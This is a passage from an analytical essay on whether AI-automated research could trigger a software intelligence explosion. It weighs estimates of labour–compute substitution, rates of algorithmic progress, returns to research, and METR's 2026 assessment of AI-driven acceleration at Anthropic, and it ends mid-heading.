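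The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests, because the conditions describe what happens as labour grows without limit. A σ slightly below 1 still allows a very large acceleration. For example, at a σ of 0.87 (a ρ of −0.15), growth can't become infinite, but research could speed up about 200-fold before reaching the ceiling described earlier.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy labour and compute until the last dollar spent on each adds equally to the result. With a CES function, this gives

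C_E / L = [((1 − a) / a) × (w / p)]^σ

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Taking logarithms turns σ into the slope of a straight line:

ln(C_E / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / p)

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company buys 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget falls. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much and the shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much and compute's share rises.

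Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data firm PitchBook, wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They assumed that AI did none of the research in this period. The slope was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

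Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest models, so the compute needed for a useful experiment grows as those models do. The number of such experiments is

N = x × C_E / C_T

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is informative, x is 1,000. This version adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is a strict bottleneck.

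### Why one change reverses the answer

An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, chips become ten times cheaper per calculation, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold fall in the relative price of compute has produced a hundredfold rise in its relative quantity, so σ is 2. The company now spends ten times as much on compute per researcher, so compute takes a larger share of its budget, as one would expect if the two inputs are substitutes.

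Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each experiment at a fixed fraction of that scale takes 100 times as much compute and costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is zero. On this reading, the company spent a larger share of its budget on experiments when their price rose, because it couldn't replace them with researchers.

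The real data follow this pattern. The price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu also tried different samples and methods.

| Data or method | σ, all research compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
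| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case. But with the different compute prices, the first version gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, which makes labour and compute mild complements.

Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the first version. If total research compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but it completely changed the result. This is a fair point, but training compute rose as calculations became cheaper, and a regression with so few observations can't reliably separate the two trends.

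### Problems with the data

The weakest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on it, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

This assumption is a particular problem in the frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, but the regression is meant to measure how companies trade those experiments against staff. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount can vary in the compute-to-labour ratio, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption could make this estimate badly wrong.

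The ratio itself is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu used a ratio of one to three, not nine to one. The slope would not be affected if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but it would be if the ratio changed over the decade.

Another difficulty is that Whitfill and Wu collected salaries for many of the observations and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which have become far more valuable since the 2010s, so the actual cost of a researcher may have risen much more than salaries. Companies may also have paid unusual prices for compute, since they got some of it through partnerships with the cloud companies that invested in them.

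The regression gives each company its own permanent level of productivity. That is hard to defend for OpenAI, which was a small nonprofit laboratory in 2016 and was selling a product to a mass market by 2024. Nor is a company choosing the cheapest mix of inputs for research if it buys chips partly to serve future customers, or can't train new staff as fast as it would like to hire them.

Even without these problems, the estimates are imprecise. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and anything up to 0.7 for the second. The frontier result is therefore compatible with the value from manufacturing. In a paper with Tom Cunningham and six others, Whitfill and Wu call their own findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, was not overwhelming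 and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A laboratory with fewer chips

Another way to judge a value of σ is by what it implies about companies very different from today's. The table shows the speed of software research relative to the starting point, using the CES function with a labour weight of 0.55.

| σ | A tenth of the compute | No compute at all | Tenfold uplift |
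|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.87 | 0.32 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

If σ were 2.58, a company with no experiment compute would still do research at 38% of its normal speed. That is not credible in a field where so many good ideas fail in testing. The first estimate may describe how companies responded to price changes over one decade, but it can't hold for every mix of labour and compute.

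Some companies have much less compute than the leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that they can make up for a tenfold gap by copying others' discoveries. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that borrowed ideas also need testing. This counts against very high values of σ. It is weaker evidence about the range from 0.3 to 1, because these companies have ordinary human staff, and nobody has yet observed a company that is short of chips but has 100 times the usual research labour.

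### A laboratory with slower staff

Greenblatt and Lifland test the opposite change by imagining three companies with the same total compute but staff who work at very different speeds. The number of chips per researcher shows how extreme the comparison is.

| Company | H100 chips | Researchers | Chips per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 500 million | 800 | 625,000 |
| NormalCorp | 10 million | 4,000 | 2,500 |
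| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 |

To its fast-thinking staff, AutomatedCorp effectively has only 200,000 chips, which is less compute than OpenAI had when Greenblatt and Lifland were writing in 2025. Their estimate of a 20-fold gain assumes that the extra time and talent would far outweigh having so few chips at a time.

A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post objected that SlowCorp would fail partly because its methods suited a different mix of inputs. Nobody today knows what to do with 625,000 chips per researcher. If AI research had always had slow staff and abundant chips, training runs might finish in a day and software would choose most of the settings. The commenter added that research compute did grow by seven orders of magnitude, but over many years, so the field had time to adapt.

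If this is right, σ is lower just after a sudden change than it is once an organisation has adapted. SlowCorp then does badly both because it lacks labour and because its methods are unsuitable, and only the labour effect has a counterpart in AutomatedCorp's gain. A company that would do ten times worse with slow staff might therefore gain less than ten times from fast ones. However, AutomatedCorp would have plenty of researchers to redesign its methods.

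A related point from the same discussion is that a company with too few researchers can use spare chips to try thousands of variations automatically, as a crude substitute for thinking. It is less clear what a company with too few chips would do with spare researchers once its experiments were well designed.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

A company could get around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments. In the frontier version of their model, Whitfill and Wu assume that this works only down to some fixed fraction of the largest AI model's size.

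The best evidence for a limit on how far researchers can make up for scarce compute is that some discoveries seem to need capable models. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's post asked whether researchers could have invented tool use or reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 (2019). Those models may have been too weak for the experiments to show anything. Another participant wrote that many ideas help small models but do nothing for large ones, or make them worse, and guessed that companies usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final scale.

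However, some methods developed on small models also work on much larger ones, which a strict limit would rule out. Developers still use the Transformer, for example, which researchers invented when the largest models were tiny by today's standards. Other methods don't carry over, so researchers probably learn less from smaller experiments but still learn something.

A company can also aim for a smaller training run. One reply to the objection suggested that AutomatedCorp could use 10²⁵ calculations, about a thousandth of what would otherwise be possible. By the reply's estimate, the company would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which may be acceptable if research then goes many times faster.

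The choice of target also affects whether σ matters. If a company keeps the capability of its target model fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of experiments its chips can run and the amount of AI labour. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion becomes λ > β. If the company instead uses each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model, each experiment needs as much compute as before, and the condition depends on σ again. In practice, a company could do some of each.

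There is some direct evidence that more thinking gets more out of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, ran Opus 5.0 at four levels of reasoning. At the highest level, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The more it wrote, the more compute its improvements saved. So labour can make up for some compute, but four settings of one model are too few to show where the gains stop.

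AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected large but limited gains. They thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. If those figures are ceilings on the speed of software research, they imply a σ between about 0.46 and 0.79.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

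In July 2026, Thomas Kwa estimated uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in merged code, asking how much more research the extra code implied given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. The estimate concerns a different kind of substitution, so it isn't evidence on whether researchers can make up for scarce compute.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only this half, and that they divide their time in the most productive way. Let g be the speed-up per hour of coding, M the rise in code output and U the overall uplift. A CES function of coding and other work gives

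U = [½ × g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

In these formulas, σ is the elasticity between coding and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. When M is 8, each value of σ determines g and U.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
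| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, researchers shift their time to other work, so an eightfold rise in code requires an enormous speed-up in coding. When σ is high, they spend almost all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The effects cancel most closely when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, so the close cancellation here is partly luck.

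The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa fixed at half for simplicity. In the Cobb-Douglas case, uplift is 8 to the power of that share, so a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3.

Kwa's lower bound on σ comes from the same table. If other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, however fast AI wrote code. σ could be below 0.5 only if coding has become more than 23 times as fast and researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it, and Kwa finds both unlikely. A reader of the forum version of Kwa's note pointed out that the argument also assumes that no code is wasted.

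None of this puts a lower bound on σ between labour and compute. Researchers could switch easily between coding and thinking even if both were useless without enough chips. Kwa estimates labour input, and its effect on the pace of research still depends on σ between labour and compute. An uplift of 2.83 makes software research 1.9 times as fast if that σ is 2.58, 1.8 times as fast if it is 1, 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.33, and no faster if it is zero.

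The uplift estimate may also be too high because AI can make code wordier. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8-fold increase in output by a central figure of 1.83 would leave a real increase of 4.4-fold. Kwa combined this with a model in which AI helps less with important code, and got an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because output grew from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the spring of 2026, and AI was probably already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

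People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and an entire statistical analysis redone for a single check. Some people may enjoy coding with AI and do too much of it. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold, after allowing for wordiness and low-value work. The uplift would then be about 1.6. The lower bound on σ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2 if researchers still spend at least 17% of their time coding.

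Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This method should be less sensitive to wordy code than counting lines, but it still counts work that wasn't worth doing.

### An experiment that could settle it

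Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would avoid most of the problems with market data, because each team's mix would be determined by chance rather than by prices and company strategy. The experiment would be expensive, so they also suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour, and a still cheaper one that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

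The survey could reveal a severe bottleneck but not a mild one. Under Cobb-Douglas, multiplying the gain from doubling one input by the gain from doubling the other gives exactly the gain from doubling both. When σ is 0.33, the product is 20% smaller than the joint gain, a difference that managers might notice. When σ is 0.87, it is less than 2% smaller, which is far too little for anyone to judge.

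Larger differences in labour would be more informative. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, research would go about 13 times as fast if σ is 1, but only 8.5 times as fast if σ is 0.87. A company could give one team 100 times as much AI labour, though not 100 times as many people. The trial would need to last long enough for teams to adapt their methods to the new mix of labour and compute. The company would also have to test the winning ideas in a large training run, since gains that appeared only in small models wouldn't settle the dispute about frontier experiments.

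## How fast does research improve software, and does it get harder?

Even if AI labour could make up for scarce compute, a software intelligence explosion would depend on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To estimate r, forecasters need the growth rates of both software efficiency and research effort, and the software rate is more uncertain.

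### Measuring software efficiency

One way to measure software progress is to choose a level of performance, find successive models that reach it with less training compute, and measure how fast the compute falls. Often only a few models qualify, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, the reduction over a year would be 244-million-fold.

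The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size, N, and the amount of text it learns from, D:

error = c + A / N_eff^x + B / D_eff^y

N_eff is the model's actual size, N, and D_eff is the actual amount of training text, D, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. The factors represent better software, which makes a newer model perform as if it were larger and had learned from more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so software efficiency grows at the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

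Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so software efficiency grew 2.7× a year (95% confidence interval: 1.8× to 6.3×). By extrapolation, software improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. But they observed no saving as large as 10,000× in their data, and they warned that some improvements might work only at large scale.

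Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. The review gives these estimates, including a wider range for the 2024 paper based on updated data.

| Estimate | Growth of software efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
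| The same, comparing models directly | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| The same, with a simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |

Ho's best guess of 10× a year also allows for post-training, the later stages of training when models learn to reason and carry out tasks. The estimates in the table mostly miss gains from post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Comparing GPT-3 with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of compute to train, suggests growth of 2× to 5× a year without reasoning.

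### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how estimates can be distorted because companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If a company with better methods needs less data to beat its rivals, models trained on little data will do surprisingly well. The regression then understates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the error goes the other way.

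The estimated rate of progress may be much too high. It is the effect of time divided by the effect of data, and Ho and colleagues put the exponent for data at about 0.04. Controlled experiments, in which researchers hold the methods fixed, give about 0.37. An exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the whole estimate were wrong by that factor, software would have improved by only about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, and the exponents could differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models in the data.

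Experiments avoid this bias. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The large exception was the move from the LSTM, the earlier design for language models, to the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

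This gap widens with scale, so the total gain depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute used to train notable models in 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6× |
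| Total | About 3,360× |

The total gain equals growth of 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute as training runs grow. For a small run of 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain might be only 20×, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

The measured rate therefore also depends on which old method one compares with. If a series of ever larger Transformers all use the same methods, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

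But the evidence for these large gains comes from very small models. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, so applying their results to 2023 models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving in a recent year when, according to Ho's review, training compute grew little. Better data is a more likely explanation.

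Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters label "algorithmic progress", meaning all progress not due to compute, actually comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter their text heavily, pay for specialised data and use other AI models to generate more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public dataset from each year. Six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for six years of better model design.

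Together, the new designs and data improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×, so this is another case in which software gains do not simply multiply. The experiment used small training runs and easy tests, and left out AI-generated data. Careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

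Some of the gains from data are also poor evidence about the frontier. With distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, and published figures usually count only the small model's training. The early model DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but a developer still has to train the larger model first.

Other innovations hardly show up in these measures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes changes that mainly let models handle much longer texts without running out of memory. Patel and Han likewise think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs workable. A compute multiplier measures such gains poorly, because the old method may be unable to produce a comparable model with any realistic amount of compute.

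### From growth rates to returns

When research effort grows steadily, software growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. Forecasters can therefore calculate r from two growth rates:

r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

If software research did not get harder (β = 0), growing research effort would make progress faster and faster. Ho and colleagues compared the rate of progress before and after several dates and found no strong evidence of a dramatic speed-up, even though the field had grown enormously. Their test could have missed a smaller speed-up, but their finding is the basic evidence that research gets harder. The remaining questions are mostly how large β is and whether AI can increase research effort fast enough to overcome it.

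Suppose experiment compute has been growing fourfold a year, research staff 1.6-fold and software efficiency threefold. With weights of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour, research effort grows by

4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3

times a year, or 1.21 doublings. Software grows by 1.58 doublings, so r is 1.58/1.21, or about 1.3. Each doubling of all research inputs more than doubles software efficiency, which is above the threshold for an explosion.

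In a software intelligence explosion, though, AI increases only the labour. Doubling labour with fixed compute multiplies research effort by 2^0.6, so the relevant figure is 0.6 × 1.3, or about 0.8, which is below the threshold, and progress would slow down. The same historical data would imply that progress speeds up if experiment compute could grow too.

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of software progress, with the same growth in compute and staff.

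| Growth of S per year | r, all inputs | r, labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6× | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.8 | 1.7 |

With these inputs, labour alone crosses the threshold if software improves more than about fourfold a year. The published estimates fall both above and below that rate. The calculation also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the supply of AI labour, but the supply could grow faster if better models are also better researchers. If software improves threefold a year, labour alone would reach the threshold if each 1% increase in efficiency raised the supply of AI labour by 1.27%.

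Errors in the inputs also matter, because undercounting their growth makes r too high. For example, Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI used a constant share of American computing resources. They acknowledge that the share probably rose, since Nvidia's revenue went from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

### Cheaper experiments and larger training runs

The calculation for labour alone leaves out the argument that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. Eth and Davidson also make this argument in their work for Forethought. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software efficiency rose, both inputs would grow together and the relevant r would be 1.3 again, not 0.8.

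Even partial savings would matter. Let θ be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. In the example, the relevant r is then

(0.6 + 0.4 × θ) × 1.3

This reaches 1 when θ is about 0.4. So the loop could accelerate even if most of each efficiency gain went into building more capable models, whose experiments use as much compute as before. The reply is weakest if the most useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs. Disagreement about whether they do also made estimates of σ so uncertain.

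The usual calculation of r attributes all software progress to research, but some of it may come from applying existing methods in larger training runs. With software growing 10× a year, r for labour alone is 1.7. If half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from larger runs, r would fall to about 0.8. Progress would then slow once training compute stopped growing, even if AI supplied plenty of researchers and ran experiments that needed little compute.

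Subtracting every scale-dependent gain would be wrong, however. Someone had to discover the Transformer, and it saved developers a lot of compute at the scale they already had. AI researchers might discover other methods that work especially well at today's scale. But these methods can look unremarkable in small experiments, so finding them may take a lot of compute.

Improvements in data may be easier to automate. Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements to datasets are the kind AI researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. There may be less left to gain from filtering existing text, since the web is finite, and much depends on how well AI-generated data works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop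 progress from accelerating.

In a review for Epoch AI, Ho writes that software has progressed faster than older studies assumed, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that this progress depends on larger training runs, which makes an explosion less likely. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had previously thought, but doesn't think compute bottlenecks rule it out.

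Some researchers have estimated r for particular fields. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, while the range for language models starts just above 1. Chess and vision have longer records of comparable results than language models do, but they are less relevant to modern AI research.

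### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli estimates two kinds of returns, and his conditions for an explosion are that both exceed 1. Efficiency returns describe how fast the supply of AI labour grows relative to research effort. Capability returns describe how fast automation relaxes the limit set by tasks only people can do.

The supply of AI labour depends on how much compute trained models need to run, so the calculation requires an estimate of how fast inference efficiency grows. Because there is little direct evidence of this, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training.

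| Evidence | Growth per year | Natural-log rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models, from Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classification | 2.5× | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1× | 0.09 | 1/6 |

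The weighted average growth rate is 0.92, or about 2.5× a year. Prices have fallen much faster, by 9× to 900× a year depending on the test and the score, but those figures also include cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and distillation. Research staff at leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4× a year. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

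Nobody has a complete list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability returns from METR's time horizons:

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of time horizons, s is the share of that growth due to software, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The exponent k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. With Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The other main values are 46% for s and 0.61 for σ. The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

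The estimate of k comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52, which would cut capability returns to about 1.4. But the baseline uses a time horizon that doubles every 131 days. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR found in November 2026, capability returns would be about 4.1.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

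| Which returns exceed 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The median capability return in the simulations is 2.01, lower than the baseline of 3.45 because many simulations use smaller values of k and σ. Efficiency returns are still lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, so better estimates of time horizons would do little to resolve the question.

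The rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest of the variance depends on how the inputs combine. Explosions occur in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. For example, changing the weights in the efficiency estimate can move efficiency returns from about 1.4, using only the inference prices, to 0.1, using only the gains that don't depend on scale.

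### What the calibration leaves out

The baseline's most important omission is experiment compute. The baseline divides efficiency growth by staff growth alone, so it attributes to researchers gains that came partly from having more chips. Tadepalli gives an alternative growth rate of 1.15 for research inputs, in which experiment compute has a weight of about two thirds. Using this rate lowers efficiency returns to 0.8. If experiment compute stopped growing and each experiment needed as much compute as before, only labour's weight of about one third would count, and returns would be below 0.3.

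Counting a different group of researchers could move the result just as far in the other direction. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give efficiency returns of about 4.4. Staff at the leading companies are a better measure if those companies make most of the important discoveries, but much of the efficiency data comes from open models and published research. The periods don't match either, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the training estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012.

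In many other forecasts, a main cause of acceleration is AI that chooses research directions better than any human. Tadepalli's model counts this ability only as a gain in efficiency, and past efficiency gains provide little evidence of how valuable it would be.

The calibration also leaves out full automation, which would remove the capability condition. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, so full automation would raise the share of simulations with an explosion only from 49% to 56%, unless it also changed how fast efficiency improved.

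## How much of the 2026 acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI?

Most of the data behind estimates of r come from years in which AI did little research. Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer whose progress sped up while its own models were helping it a lot. Forecasters attribute anywhere from less than half to most of this acceleration to AI. They disagree mainly about how to count the extra experiments that faster researchers run.

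### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They worked the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

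The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

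As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval covers uncertainty from errors in each model's score but not from the choice of models to include. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may arise because the index understates Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

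A single jump in capability could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change more likely. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old trend also fits the data quite well. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify in Mythos came from human research and not from AI help. If that is right and Mythos was a jump, part of the measured acceleration is a one-off human contribution.

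METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's help alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

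Outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure in some detail, but not the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for the 80% are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

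The result was higher than Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected. He had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra starts from the doubling of progress and infers what uplift could have caused it.

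Training compute grew no faster than before, so the extra progress must have come from software. Let x be the speed of overall progress relative to the old rate, and s the share of the old progress that came from software. Since growth rates add, software progress must have sped up by a factor of

1 + (x − 1) / s

For a doubling, this is 2.5 if software used to account for two thirds of progress and 3 if it accounted for half. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because both the total acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

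Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute have equal weight, so the speed of software research rises with the square root of uplift. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes an uplift of 2² to 3², or 4 to 9. The range would be 3.5 to 7.4 with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, and 10 to 39 with an exponent of 0.3.

These figures apply only at the start of the acceleration. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up from a one-off uplift fades, and uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates an uplift of 10 after several months of acceleration.

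The required uplift grows quickly as the acceleration continues. Suppose research effort used to grow 2.4× a year, just enough to keep software progress steady, and software progress then runs at twice its old speed for six months. In those six months, research gets as much harder as it used to in a year, so it ends up 1.55 times as hard as it would have been on the old path. Research effort must then be 2 × 1.55 = 3.1 times what it would have been without AI. With equal weights, that takes an uplift of 3.1², or 9.6, compared with 4 at the start. If software progress had instead run at 2.5 times its old speed, the required uplift would have risen from 6.25 to about 23. So 10 is a reasonable figure, but it depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted and how strong it has been.

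### The twelvefold figure from staff

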